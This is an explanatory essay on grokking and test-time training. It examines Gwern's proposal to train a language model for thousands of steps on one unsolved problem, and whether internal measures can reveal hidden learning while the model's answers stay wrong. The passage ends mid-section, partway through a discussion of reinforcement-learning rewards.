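# Detecting hidden learning during long test-time training: what internal measures of grokking can and cannot show

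## Grokking, test-time training and the proposal to combine them

Grokking is generalization that begins long after a neural network has fitted its training data. For thousands of training steps, the network answers every training example correctly but gets most new examples wrong, and then it begins to get the new ones right too. Test-time training updates a model's weights on the problem it has been asked to solve. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, Gwern (2024) proposed combining the two by continuing to train a language model on one hard problem, perhaps for thousands of steps, in the hope that a new solution eventually appears. He noted that the model's answers might stay the same for most of such a run, and he knew of no good way to tell from the model's internals whether anything was happening.

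### A small network that learns to add

Much of what researchers know about grokking comes from toy arithmetic. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to add modulo 113. This means adding two numbers between 0 and 112, dividing by 113 and keeping the remainder, so 100 + 50 gives 37. The input has three tokens: the first number, the second number and an equals sign. A token is one unit of text, usually a word or part of a word in a language model. Each number is a bare symbol, and nothing in the input shows that 57 comes after 56, so the network can learn how the symbols relate only from the examples.

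Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers by which it multiplies its inputs on the way to an answer. This network has a little over 220,000 of them. The calculation ends in 113 logits, one score for each possible answer, and the highest score is the network's answer. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities and penalizes the network for putting little probability on the right answer $c$:

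$$\ell = -\log \frac{e^{o_c}}{\sum_{j=0}^{112} e^{o_j}}$$

Here $o_j$ is the logit for answer $j$. A network that spreads its probability evenly over all 113 answers has a loss of log 113, about 4.7, and one that puts 99% on the right answer has a loss of about 0.01. The training loss is the average of this loss over all training examples. Each training step moves the weights a little in a direction that should lower the training loss.

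There are 12,769 possible sums. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of them, roughly 3,800, and held out the other 8,900 or so. Held-out accuracy is the share of the held-out sums that the network gets right. A network that has only memorized its training answers has no basis for answering the others, and random guessing scores under 1%.

Nanda and colleagues also used weight decay, a rule that steadily shrinks the weights. It is commonly written as a penalty added to the training loss, $\frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$, where $\theta$ stands for all the weights and $\alpha$ sets the strength, but the optimizer in this experiment shrinks the weights directly. At their settings, every weight shrinks by 0.1% per step unless the updates from the training data offset this, so a weight that contributes nothing halves in about 700 steps.

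The run lasted 40,000 steps, each using the whole training set. Training accuracy reached 100% early, but held-out accuracy stayed low until around step 10,000 and then climbed to nearly 100%. During the plateau in between, which lasted thousands of steps, the network got every training sum right, but its accuracy on new sums could not be used to predict that it would learn to add.

### What Power and colleagues observed

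Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) named the effect a year earlier, in *Grokking*. They trained a two-layer transformer to fill in the blanks of operation tables, in which each row and column is a symbol and each cell holds the result of combining the two. Their most extreme example is division modulo 97. Trained on half the table, the network got nearly all of that half right within 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the held-out half barely moved until step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to catch up. Held-out loss rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000, which is usually a sign that a network is getting worse. Power and colleagues had switched weight decay off for this run to emphasize how late generalization can come.

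Delays like this one are typical when the training data are barely sufficient. With more data, training and validation accuracy tend to rise together. The wait for generalization grows quickly as data are removed. On a table of permutations of five objects, when the network trained on 25 to 30% of the cells, removing 1% of the data lengthened the median wait by 40 to 50%. Five such cuts would make it five to eight times as long. The time needed to fit the training data stayed within the same range throughout. Weight decay helped more than any other intervention tested, and more than halved the data required compared with most of them.

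On some tables, networks did not generalize within the budget of 100,000 steps. Those trained on $x^3 + xy^2 + y$ modulo 97 only memorized their data, even with 95% of the table to learn from. But the division run had also generalized little by step 100,000 (though it lacked weight decay, which would probably have sped it up). A network that will grok at step 500,000 can therefore have the same accuracy at step 100,000 as one that will never grok.

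### The usual explanation

In the usual account of grokking, two solutions form inside the network at different speeds. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) gives an explicit version of this account, using "circuit" loosely for any internal mechanism that turns inputs into logits. A memorizing circuit stores the training answers, while a general circuit carries out a method that works on every input. In the addition network, this method treats numbers as rotations around a circle. The memorizing circuit forms first because it is quicker to learn.

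Once the network gets every training answer right, it can still lower the training loss by becoming more confident. This takes larger logits, which ordinarily require larger weights, but weight decay shrinks the weights. Training therefore favors the circuit that produces large logits from small weights, a property Varma and colleagues call efficiency. If the general circuit is more efficient than the memorizing circuit, strength shifts to the general circuit and held-out accuracy rises.

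Varma and colleagues tested this reasoning in a deliberately crude simulation with two lookup tables, one correct everywhere and one correct only on the training data. Gradient descent set the strength of each. When the general table learned more slowly but needed less weight, held-out loss fell late, as it does in grokking. When the general table needed more weight, held-out loss never fell, and when both tables learned at the same speed, it fell without the delay. The simulation shows that the three conditions are enough to produce the effect, but not that real networks meet them.

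Varying the size of the dataset gave a better test. A memorizing circuit needs more weight for each example it stores, while a general circuit does not, so memorizing should require less weight below some critical dataset size. Varma and colleagues predicted that a network that had already grokked would return to memorizing if they kept training it on a dataset well below that size. It did, and they named the effect ungrokking. Near the critical size, they found networks that generalized late and only partially, with 83% held-out accuracy in the example they show.

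Nanda and colleagues had earlier reached a compatible conclusion by identifying the parts of a trained addition network and looking for the same parts at earlier points in training. The network memorized until about step 1,400. Between steps 1,400 and 9,400, the general mechanism formed while training loss and held-out loss both stayed flat. Held-out loss then dropped between steps 9,400 and 14,000, as weight decay removed the memorized answers. The drop therefore came after some 8,000 steps of hidden progress, meaning change inside the network that brought it closer to a general solution before its observed performance improved.

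Detecting grokking in advance across tasks requires that networks generally develop the general algorithm gradually. Beren Millidge suggested in 2022 that a network instead wanders at random among weight settings that all fit the training data until it happens upon one that generalizes. If that were all that happened, there might be nothing to detect beforehand. Gwern's essay draws on both pictures. In one passage the network walks randomly out of the memorizing solution, or gets "catapulted" out of it, and in another a general algorithm develops gradually inside the network. For modular addition the evidence favors gradual development. It is less clear how far that applies to other tasks, because the theory of grokking remains unsettled. The addition networks did not grok without weight decay or some other form of regularization (any rule that discourages memorizing), but the division network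 of Power and colleagues did grok without weight decay. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) lists further accounts, including ones that start from oscillations in the loss or from the scale of the initial weights. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) notes that nobody has unified them, possibly because they describe one process at several levels.

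### Training on the problem at hand

In all these experiments, the researchers kept the training examples strictly separate from the test examples. Language models usually have a similar boundary between training and use, because the developer freezes the weights after training and gives every user the same ones. Test-time training removes this boundary. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026), one of several recent works on training for a single problem, defines test-time training as training that sets up a potentially different learning problem for each test instance. *A Decision-Theoretic View of Test-Time Training* (2026) defines it more narrowly, as updating the model's parameters using only the prompt.

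Dynamic evaluation is the older form of the idea for language models. Gwern, in *Dynamic Evaluation*, traces it to work by Mikolov and colleagues in 2010. The model goes through a text one token at a time. It predicts the next token, receives a score for the prediction, and then takes a gradient step on the token that actually came. With $\theta_t$ for the weights at position $t$ and $\ell_t$ for the loss on the next token, *GradLev* (2026) writes this as

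$$\theta_{t+1} = U(\theta_t, \nabla_\theta \ell_t(\theta_t))$$

where $U$ is the update rule, in the simplest case a small step against the gradient. Scoring comes before updating, so the model gets no credit for a token it has just trained on. With ordinary evaluation the weights would stay at their starting values from the first token to the last.

Dynamic evaluation helps largely because patterns recur in text. *Dynamic Evaluation of Neural Sequence Models* (2017) reports that the updated models assign higher probability to these recurring patterns. *Mind the Gap* (2021) applied the method to a model trained on documents from before 2018, updating it as it processed newer ones. The method suits Gwern's purposes because it needs no answer key. The model trains by predicting the text itself, so it can train on the wording of a question that nobody has yet answered.

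### Dynamic grokking

Gwern's proposal starts from the human experience of working on a problem for days, getting nowhere, and then having an insight. When he wrote it, he saw no equivalent for a language model. If a batch of attempts with written-out reasoning failed, there was no simple way to apply more computation to the problem. Even OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, seemed to him to hit a limit set by how much text it could hold at once. He suspects that in people, each attempt changes the brain a little, with no visible progress until the changes add up to a new way of attacking the problem. He doubts that the brain is unconsciously searching through a tree of possibilities. He argues that the closest equivalent in a language model is dynamic evaluation, run many times on the same input.

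The resulting loop, which he calls dynamic grokking, goes as follows.

1. Update the model's weights by dynamic evaluation on the problem.
2. Have the updated model write a new attempt at a solution.
3. Stop if the attempt is correct, or if the compute has run out.
4. Otherwise go back to the first step, keeping the changed weights.

Gwern expects the model to memorize the problem's text almost at once. It might then go through thousands of updates, "hopefully gradually changing deep within", and eventually write solutions that the original model would not have produced in tens of thousands of tries. The loop requires some way to check an attempt, which may be available for mathematical proofs and computer programs but not for open-ended questions.

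He adds several options. One is a "sleep" step, which periodically runs the update with heavy weight decay. The name comes from a theory, discussed earlier in the essay, that connections in the brain grow stronger during the day and shrink back together overnight. On Varma and colleagues' account, much of the proposal's effect would come from this optional step, because weight decay is what penalizes a memorized solution. Other options add the best attempts so far to the input, or vary the input so that successive updates are less redundant.

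The same account also gives a reason to doubt that the loop would grok. Varma and colleagues expect memorizing to be the more efficient solution when the dataset is very small, for instance fewer than five examples. A single problem is about as small as a dataset can get, even if its text contains a few hundred tokens to predict. Heavy weight decay might then reinforce the memorized text, and long training might erode general skills the model already had, as in ungrokking. Gwern anticipates the worry about lost skills, arguing that large pretrained models have too much spare capacity to forget in this way. Such a model also starts with general mechanisms that a small network has to build from scratch. But Gwern reports no run of the loop, and Varma and colleagues did not study large language models, so the disagreement is unresolved.

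Gwern claims little for the idea. He rates his confidence in the essay as a whole as "unlikely", though its main proposal is to train far larger models on far less data, and dynamic grokking is an appendix. He also writes that he knows of no relevant prior art, since hardly anyone used dynamic evaluation and the few methods that did train on a model's own reasoning mostly kept only the better attempts. That claim is harder to maintain since *Consolidating Reasoning with Test-Time Training* (2026), which takes a set of the model's reasoning attempts at a question, runs gradient steps on them and draws the final answer from the updated model. Like Gwern's proposal, the method updates the model on its own attempts and then has it try again. However, it uses a fixed number of steps to pool what the attempts already contain, and does not keep training through a long plateau in the hope of something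 new.

The number of steps in a run also reveals little about what the run did to the model, since three thousand updates could alter it heavily or hardly at all. In *Beyond Update Counts*, Zhao, Yin and colleagues (2026) point out that test-time methods may change the model's own weights, a small add-on called an adapter, or a separate memory, and that a total doesn't show what changed or when.

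At the end of the appendix, Gwern accepts that researchers could study dynamic grokking on the usual toy problems, but he finds it unclear how anyone could learn, "even in principle", whether it is working on a specific problem. The outputs, tokens or logits, might not change at all for many iterations. He writes that all the internal metrics for grokking he had seen were "unscalable, architecture/problem-specific, noisy, or otherwise flawed", but does not name them.

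Sean Goedecke's *Overtraining as the path to human-like AI* raises the same problem for its main proposal, where billions of dollars are at stake. Such a run is "going to look like it failed until the moment it succeeds", and Goedecke wonders whether any laboratory would keep paying for it. Someone running the loop on a single problem would spend less but face the same decision. After 3,000 updates and 3,000 wrong answers, another thousand updates may produce the solution or only more wrong answers. How could they tell whether the run is learning or stuck?

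## What it means for outputs to stay unchanged

Unchanged tokens and unchanged logits, the two cases Gwern mentioned, leave very different amounts of room for hidden learning. Someone watching the loop could find any of the following:

- Every sampled answer is still wrong.
- The most likely token at each position is the same as before, so a model that always picks the top token writes the same answer.
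- The logits on this problem are the same, both over its text and over every answer the model could write.
- The logits are the same on every possible input.

If a model's logits stay the same on every input, they stay the same on this problem. Unchanged logits on this problem mean that the most likely tokens and the chance of sampling a correct answer also stay the same. A series of wrong answers does not imply that any of these have stayed the same.

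### Wrong answers and a rising chance of success

Suppose training raises the model's chance of a correct answer from one in a billion to one in 100,000. To look for the improvement, someone draws 10,000 answers from the updated model. The chance that all of them are wrong is

$$(1 - 10^{-5})^{10{,}000} \approx e^{-0.1} \approx 0.90$$

The original model would almost certainly have produced 10,000 wrong answers too. About nine times in ten, then, the test shows no difference between the two models, even though their chances of success differ by a factor of 10,000. The tester would need about 300,000 answers from the updated model to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

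The same improvement looks modest token by token. If the correct answer is one particular sequence of 200 tokens, its probability is the product of 200 token probabilities, and the average per token (the geometric mean) is the 200th root:

$$(10^{-9})^{1/200} \approx 0.90 \qquad\qquad (10^{-5})^{1/200} \approx 0.94$$

An average per-token probability of 0.99 would give the whole answer a 13% chance, and 0.997 would give it 55%. Nearly all of the visible rise in the success rate therefore comes from roughly the last percentage point of per-token probability, after a long increase that sampling cannot detect.

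Gwern's loop makes detection harder because it writes only one attempt per round. If the chance of success grew by a constant factor each step, from one in a billion at the start to one in 100,000 at step 3,000, a run with one attempt per step would still have a better than 99% chance of producing 3,000 wrong answers. A run stuck at one in a billion would look the same at that point. Yet if the growth continued at the same rate, the improving run would have an even chance of finding a solution by about step 4,750. Real training may not improve this steadily, but wrong answers alone cannot show whether the chance of success is rising.

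### Scores with a threshold

Any pass-or-fail score can hide gradual change in this way. In the addition networks, the margin is the right number's logit minus the highest logit of any wrong number. If the margin on a held-out sum rises slowly from −8 to −0.1, the loss on that sum falls throughout, but the answer stays wrong until another small increase makes the margin positive.

A language model that always picks the most likely token can also give the same output while its probabilities change. At one decisive position, the probability of the right token could rise from 0.01% to 45% while a wrong token stays at 50%. The model would still write the same wrong answer, word for word. Sampling from the probabilities would be more informative, because the model would now pick the right token almost half the time.

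The natural remedy is to track the finer score, the loss on the correct answer. In the 200-token example, it falls clearly, from 20.7 to 11.5. But computing this loss requires the correct answer, which nobody has for an unsolved problem. A proof or program checker cannot replace that answer if it only reports whether each finished attempt is correct. Researchers could test this approach on a problem with a known solution, but the loss would still measure the likelihood of only one wording of that solution. A model might become more likely to solve the problem another way while becoming less likely to produce the reference solution.

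A finer score can also improve when nothing useful is happening. Suppose a network assigns logits of 2, 1 and 0 to three possible answers to a training example, and the first answer is correct. The network gives that answer a probability of 67%. Doubling every logit raises the probability to 87% and cuts the loss by two thirds, but leaves the ranking of the answers unchanged. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) call this naïve loss minimization in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*. They found that once their networks had fitted the training data, the updates pointed largely in the direction that scales up the logits. In the output layers, the cosine similarity between the updates and that direction reached 0.9, where 1 means the same direction. A falling loss on a text that the model has already memorized may therefore mean only that the model is becoming more certain of it.

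### The same logits on one problem

If the logits stay the same across every answer the model could write, its chance of solving the problem has not changed. Any learning must either have changed its outputs on other inputs or not yet have changed any outputs.

In practice, "the logits on this problem" can easily mean only the logits over the problem's text. In dynamic evaluation, that text corresponds to the training examples, and the solution that follows corresponds to a held-out example. Logits over a memorized text could stay the same while the logits over possible solutions change.

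*Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (Kumar and Sankaranarayanan, 2026) proves that, in principle, a network's held-out accuracy can rise while its outputs on the training data stay fixed. The proof uses a network with one hidden layer that adds numbers modulo a prime of at least 101. The network is trained on just under half of the possible sums, from starting weights chosen by hand. One group of hidden units gives the right answer to every training sum by a small margin. Another group is active only on held-out sums, where it pushes the network toward wrong answers. In an idealized run with the output layer frozen, weight decay shrinks this second group until the first group determines the network's answers there. Held-out accuracy rises from zero to 100%, while the logits on the training sums do not change.

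Kumar and Sankaranarayanan also proved that much the same happens when both layers train, provided the run starts close enough to the constructed weights. The training logits may now shift slightly, but the network still gets every training sum right and the training loss varies by less than half a percent. The theorem shows that fixed logits on the training data do not always mean a network has stopped learning, though it does not show that a network starting from random weights would ever reach such a state.

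### The same function from different weights

Even identical logits on every input leave something open, as the smallest possible example shows. Take a network with one neuron, an input weight $a$ and an output weight $b$. For an input $x$ it computes

$$f(x) = a \cdot b \cdot x$$

The network multiplies its input by 4 whether its weights are (4, 1) or (2, 2), so both settings give the same output for every input.

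They nevertheless respond differently to further training. Let $g$ be the slope of the loss with respect to the product $ab$, and $\eta$ the size of the training step. One step of gradient descent changes $a$ to $a - \eta g b$ and $b$ to $b - \eta g a$, so the new product is

$$a'b' = ab - \eta g\,(a^2 + b^2) + \eta^2 g^2\, ab$$

For small steps the last term hardly matters, and the sum $a^2 + b^2$ determines how fast the product changes. That sum is 17 for the weights (4, 1) and 8 for (2, 2). Suppose a new training example requires the product to be 6, with half the squared error as the loss, an input of 1 and a step size of 0.01. After one step, the first network's weights are 4.02 and 1.08, and their product is 4.34. The second network's weights are both 2.04, and their product is 4.16, so the first network has moved a little over twice as far toward the target.

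Ordinary training can move a network from one of these states toward the other. If the data keep the product near 4, weight decay still lowers $a^2 + b^2$ toward its minimum of 8, at (2, 2). The weights change a great deal and the outputs hardly at all, but the speed at which the network can learn something new falls by about half. So identical outputs do not determine how a model will learn next. The example also shows that internal movement is not always progress, since the network here learns more slowly as its weights shrink. (A later section covers the size of the weights as a progress measure.) A move from (4, 1) to (1, 4) would change both weights a lot but neither the outputs nor the speed of learning.

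### Features that improved while the loss stayed nearly flat

Kumar and Sankaranarayanan also trained networks from random starting weights. These experiments are the most direct evidence that a network can improve internally while its training loss stays nearly flat. Their main network had one hidden layer of 512 units and learned addition modulo 31. They did 20 runs, each with new starting weights and a new random selection of 768 of the 961 possible sums for training, and held out the other 193.

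Plain gradient descent takes small steps when the gradient is small. The optimizer in these runs instead took a step of fixed length at each update, however small the gradient, and also shrank the weights slightly. The weights could therefore keep changing after the loss had leveled off, though not necessarily in a useful way.

Kumar and Sankaranarayanan used earlier development runs to choose the training settings and a window to examine, from update 4,500 to update 12,000, and fixed both before starting the 20 runs. Within the window, every run got all its training sums right at every update. The training loss stayed close to 1.5 and varied by 6.3 to 7.8%. At that loss, the networks gave the right answer a probability of only a little over 20%, although guessing evenly among 31 answers would give a higher loss of 3.4. Over the same window, held-out accuracy rose from zero to between 92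 and 98%.

Most of the outputs did change. The answers to the training sums stayed the same and the average loss on them barely changed, but the answers to nearly all the held-out sums changed. Even the logits on the training sums shrank by about a third. A flat training loss means only that the average log-probability of the right answers is steady, and individual outputs can still change considerably. In terms of the four situations above, the most likely answers were unchanged only on the training data.

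The best evidence of hidden progress comes from a test Kumar and Sankaranarayanan call a refit. At regular checkpoints, they fitted a new output layer to the hidden layer's activations, using only the training sums. They tested the new layer on the held-out sums but never put it into the network. It reached 90% accuracy by update 6,500 in every run. The network itself first reached 90% between updates 9,631 and 11,665, at least 3,000 updates later. In between, the hidden layer already contained the information needed for accurate answers, but the network's own output layer was not yet using it well. A Fourier-based measure of the hidden layer rose about sixfold over the whole window.

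The loss fell by 1.5 to 3.4% as the networks went from 10 to 90% held-out accuracy, so a careful observer could perhaps have detected the improvement from it. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan tested for this with addition modulo 23, registering the criteria beforehand. The test required at least 18 of 20 new runs to reach 90% held-out accuracy without a noticeable drop in the loss, but only 10 did. They then registered a weaker test, which followed the runs only until they reached 50%, and all 20 new runs passed. Held-out accuracy can evidently rise to 50% without a noticeable drop in the loss, but the evidence is mixed for the rest of the improvement.

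It is unclear how general the effect is. After some tuning, networks with three to five hidden layers met a similar criterion in at least 38 of 40 runs at each depth, but with the same settings no run succeeded when the modulus changed to 23 or the width doubled to 512. In a one-block transformer learning addition modulo 113, the training loss even rose, by a median of 33%, while accuracy on the harder held-out sums rose from 10 to 90%. The rise in loss depended on a multiplier on the logits that shrank slowly during training. Without it, the training loss fell by 7 to 10% as the network generalized.

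In the transformer, the ordinary refit gave no early warning, reaching 50% held-out accuracy a median of 1,200 updates after the network did. It reached that level before the network only when Kumar and Sankaranarayanan restricted it to the few frequencies that carried most of the signal, which requires knowing how networks solve modular addition. The same internal measure can therefore improve thousands of updates before one network does and later than another does on the same kind of task.

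In one further set of runs, on addition modulo 101, the held-out answers stayed wrong as well. The network's held-out accuracy was zero at every recorded checkpoint while the refit's rose from 10 to 90%, and the training loss varied by less than 0.2%. This is close to what someone running Gwern's loop would face, with no visible success while the features quickly become useful. But the plateau in Gwern's loop would come after the network had memorized its training data, and these networks had not finished memorizing theirs. When the refit began to improve, they got 76 to 84% of the training sums right, and their loss was barely below that of uniform guessing.

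### Runs that have stopped

Unchanged outputs can also mean that training has broken down. Prieto and colleagues traced one such breakdown to how computers round numbers. In the common 32-bit format, adding anything much smaller than $10^{-7}$ to 1 gives exactly 1, because the format cannot store the extra digits. Softmax, the formula that turns logits into probabilities, involves this kind of sum.

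To see where the rounding occurs, let $m$ be the logarithm of the odds that the network gives the right answer. The probability of that answer is then

$$q = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m}}$$

and the loss is $\log(1 + e^{-m})$. The gradient on the right answer's logit, which tells training how hard to push that logit up, is $q - 1$. As the network grows more confident, $e^{-m}$ shrinks until the computer rounds $1 + e^{-m}$ to exactly 1. At that point the computed loss is zero and so is the push on the right answer. Prieto and colleagues named this Softmax Collapse.

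*A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) gives the limit in 32-bit arithmetic as $m \approx 16.6$. In 64-bit arithmetic it is 36.7. In bf16, a 16-bit format widely used for training large models, it is only 5.5, which corresponds to a probability of 99.6%. The paper's example has three logits, 9, −9 and −9, with the first answer correct. The true loss is about 0.00000003, but standard 32-bit software returns zero.

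Prieto and colleagues showed that this can prevent grokking. They trained small networks on addition modulo 113 without weight decay and recorded the share of training examples in collapse at each pass through the data. With larger training sets, the networks began to generalize but stopped when collapse began, which happened earlier in 32-bit than in 64-bit arithmetic. With 40% of the sums, collapse began before held-out accuracy had improved at all, so an outside observer would have seen ordinary memorization without grokking. When Prieto and colleagues replaced softmax with a function that avoids the rounding, networks of the same kind grokked on the same 40%, still without weight decay. When they deliberately set the right answer's gradient to zero, generalization stopped in much the same way as it had under collapse.

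The weights still change during collapse. Barron and colleagues point out that only the right answer's gradient rounds to zero, while the gradients that push the wrong answers down survive, so training continues on unbalanced gradients. Training can also become unstable with Adam, a widely used optimizer that divides each step by the recent size of the gradients. While every example is in collapse, the recent gradients are tiny. When a few examples drop back below the limit, their gradients return and Adam divides them by a very small number, so the network takes one huge step and the loss spikes. In a run on sums of squares modulo 97 without weight decay, such a spike cut held-out accuracy from 61% to 23%. With a corrected formula for the loss, accuracy rose smoothly to 85%.

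*Grokking or Glitching?* (2026) likewise traces these spikes to rounding and reports that they vanish in 64-bit arithmetic. It also describes a feedback loop in which rounding errors inflate the weights and logits during long training without regularization. This is a problem for internal monitoring because the weights of a stalled network may keep growing, and a measure that responds to any internal change would register this accumulated error as activity.

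Collapse could occur in Gwern's loop, because thousands of updates on one memorized text are the sort of training that drives confidence up. Barron and colleagues say that such extreme confidence is uncommon in standard large-scale training, which differs from this loop. Weight decay, as in the optional sleep step, may not be enough to prevent collapse. On modular addition with weight decay and Adam's default settings, Barron and colleagues found that confidence leveled off only at about 18, just past the 32-bit limit.

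This kind of collapse is easy to detect. Whoever runs the loop can count the tokens whose computed loss is exactly zero, much as Prieto and colleagues counted collapsed examples, and switch to 64-bit arithmetic or the corrected formula if there are many. But a model that has not collapsed may still not be learning. Weight decay and the gradient of the training loss can cancel out even without rounding error, and the weights then stop changing.

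## What can be observed when training on one problem

Researchers can see when a network groks by testing it on examples that they kept out of training and whose answers they know. Someone who trains a language model on one unsolved problem has no such examples. The table compares Nanda and colleagues' addition experiment with the loop Gwern proposed.

| | Addition network | One unsolved problem |
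|---|---|---|
| Training data | About 3,800 sums | The problem's text |
| Held-out examples | About 8,900 sums | None |
| Correct answer | Known for every sum | Unknown |
| Earlier runs | Many, some that grokked and some that did not | None that succeeded |
| Attempts | One answer per sum | Full written solutions, which a verifier can sometimes check |
| Weights and activations | Available at every step | Available at every step |

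Onset is the training step at which held-out accuracy first passes a stated threshold, so a run on one problem without held-out examples has no onset. If an internal measure rose during such a run, nobody could confirm that the model had become better at anything. If the problem's answer is also unknown, nobody can compute the model's loss on that answer.

Training on one problem provides no earlier runs with known outcomes, which researchers need to turn a measure into an alarm. They use such runs to choose the level that counts as learning and to estimate the lead time (the number of steps between the alarm and the onset of generalization) and the false alarm rate (the share of runs that never generalize but still set off the alarm). It is a large assumption that an alarm set on solved problems will carry over to an unsolved one, because the refit test of Kumar and Sankaranarayanan gave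 thousands of steps of warning in one network and none in another on the same kind of arithmetic.

When a model trains on one problem, researchers can still use the problem's text, the model's attempts, its weights and perhaps a verifier. The loss on the text soon stops being useful, because the model memorizes the text within a few updates. The attempts are more informative, because a mathematician or a second model can read them and notice a new approach even if every attempt fails. However, the new approach may be no better than the old one.

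### Why one example may be too few

Before asking how to detect grokking on a single problem, it is worth asking whether to expect it. The critical dataset size proposed by Varma and colleagues gives a reason for doubt. Let $P_{\text{mem}}(D)$ be the size of the weights that a memorizing circuit needs to produce logits of a given size on $D$ training examples, and let $P_{\text{gen}}$ be the size that a general circuit needs, whatever the number of examples. At the critical size the two are equal:

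$$P_{\text{mem}}(D_{\text{crit}}) = P_{\text{gen}}$$

Below that point, the general solution does not win however long training lasts.

Varma and colleagues measured how the two quantities change with the size of the dataset. They trained some networks on random answers, which follow no rule, so that the networks could only memorize. To get networks that used only the general method, they trained on large datasets and confirmed that more than 95% of the size of the logits came from the rotation-based calculation. The memorizing networks needed larger weights as the dataset grew, and the others did not, though individual runs varied a lot.

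For addition modulo 113, they estimated the critical size at somewhat below 1,500 sums, or about 12% of the table. They then did 200 runs just above that estimate, with between 1,500 and 2,050 sums. At least six ended with only partial generalization. Others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of passes through the data before they generalized completely. *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective* (2024) reports a similar pattern for modular addition. The network only memorized when the dataset was below the critical size. Generalization took about 3,500 steps around that size and about 500 with more data. The number of steps needed to memorize hardly changed, so the speed of memorization doesn't indicate whether a dataset is large enough.

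More weight decay does not solve the problem. The strength of weight decay affects how quickly one circuit replaces the other but, on this account, not which of them needs less weight. Varma and colleagues tested this in their ungrokking experiments. Accuracy dropped sharply from nearly perfect to nearly zero when the dataset was reduced below a certain size, and that size was almost the same for every strength of weight decay they tried. If the same holds for a language model, the heavy weight decay in Gwern's optional "sleep" step would only speed up the shift to whichever solution already needed less weight.

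It also matters which examples the network sees. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Progress Measures*, argue that the layout of the training set limits the accuracy that grokking can reach. In their analysis of modular arithmetic, a network can answer a held-out sum only if some training sum lies close to it in the table. If $C$ is the number of cells close enough to help, the share $\alpha$ of the table that a random training set must contain is at least

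$$\alpha \geq \frac{2 \ln p}{C}$$

where $p$ is the modulus. With $p = 113$ and help from cells up to four steps away, $C$ is 41 and the bound is 23%. A single training sum would cover 41 of the 12,769 cells. The exact figure deserves little weight, because the analysis measures distance along the ordinary order of the numbers, which the network does not receive. But the broader point holds for any rule. Suppose the only training example is 100 + 50 = 37. The rule "add and take the remainder" fits it, and so does "always answer 37", which takes far less weight to store.

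A problem written in English has more to predict than a single sum, since every token is a small example, but predicting those tokens is a different task from solving the problem. In the addition experiments, the held-out sums follow the same rule as the training sums, so the rule that explains the training data also gives the missing answers. But a hard conjecture can be easy to state, and a model could predict every word of the statement without being able to prove it.

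### What a pretrained model already holds

A pretrained model, unlike the toy networks, starts with general mechanisms, so one more example might only need to bring out a method that is already there. Varma and colleagues doubt that their account applies unchanged to realistic models. They explain the toy networks' abrupt improvement by assuming one group of slow, efficient circuits and one group of fast, inefficient ones, with nothing in between. They expect a realistic model to contain many circuits with a wide range of speeds and efficiencies. Improvement might then be gradual and therefore easier to notice.

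There is good evidence that training on one example can change a pretrained model a great deal. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning on a single problem. In this method, a model writes many attempts, a program scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. Their main model was Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model built for mathematics. They filled each batch with 128 copies of the problem and sampled eight attempts per copy, so each training step used 1,024 attempts. An attempt scored 1 if its final answer matched the stored answer and 0 otherwise.

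One of the problems is to find the speed of the wind pressing on a sail. The answer is the cube root of 2,048, which is about 12.7, but the stored answer is 12.8. Before any training, 58% of the model's sampled answers were 12.7 and 6% were 12.8, so most of what it had left to learn about this problem was to give the less accurate answer. Yet training on this problem alone raised the model's best score on MATH500, a set of 500 held-out mathematics problems, from 36.0% to 74.0%. Training on 1,209 problems raised it to 75.2%.

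The model mastered the sail problem before step 100, but its average score on six mathematics benchmarks rose by another 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540. With training on a geometry problem, the corresponding rise was 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000. So a model can keep improving on other problems after its score on the training problem has reached its maximum. Wang and colleagues could measure this because they had benchmarks with known answers.

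Wang and colleagues argue that this is not grokking, because weight decay hardly mattered. MATH500 accuracy reached 71.8% with only the part of the training rule that rewards correct answers, and 71.4% when weight decay was added. But the division network of Power and colleagues grokked without weight decay, which weakens this argument. The timing is better evidence against grokking. Training on one number theory problem raised MATH500 accuracy by 28 points within 20 steps, so held-out accuracy began to improve without a long delay. Wang and colleagues also attribute part of the gains to the model learning to present its answers in the expected format.

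The same experiment gives some evidence on whether long training on one problem erodes a model's general skills, as in ungrokking. After about 1,400 steps, or 1.4 million attempts, the model's reasoning on the sail problem turned into multilingual gibberish mixed with the correct calculation. At step 1,860, the model still scored 74% on MATH500, with readable solutions. This supports Gwern's view that large pretrained models do not easily forget, at least when the training rule penalizes the model for drifting far from where it began. Gwern's loop has no such penalty, and it trains on text instead of on rewards.

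However, the model could nearly solve the sail problem from the start. The result therefore shows that a single example can bring out ability a model already has, but not that training on a single hard problem can produce a solution the model cannot yet find.

### A long plateau with almost no reward

*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested the claim, made by skeptics, that reinforcement learning only makes a model more reliable at things it could already do in enough attempts. The test used programming puzzles that the model could not have seen before. Sun, Cao and colleagues adapted a 2010 browser game in which the player builds a factory that sorts robots by the colored tape they carry, and they invented a programming language for it. In the family of puzzles they studied most closely, the program must accept a robot only if its tape contains a given sequence of colors.

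They used Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a four-billion-parameter model that solved none of these puzzles in 128 attempts at each. If that covers all 100 test puzzles, the model failed 12,800 times, which rules out an average success rate much above one in 4,300 but not a rate of one in 100,000.

Training with a pass-or-fail reward got nowhere, for a reason that is easy to see from the method. The training rule compares each attempt with others at the same puzzle. If attempt $i$ earns reward $r_i$, and the group of attempts has mean reward $\bar{r}$ and standard deviation $s$, the rule reinforces the attempt in proportion to

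$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

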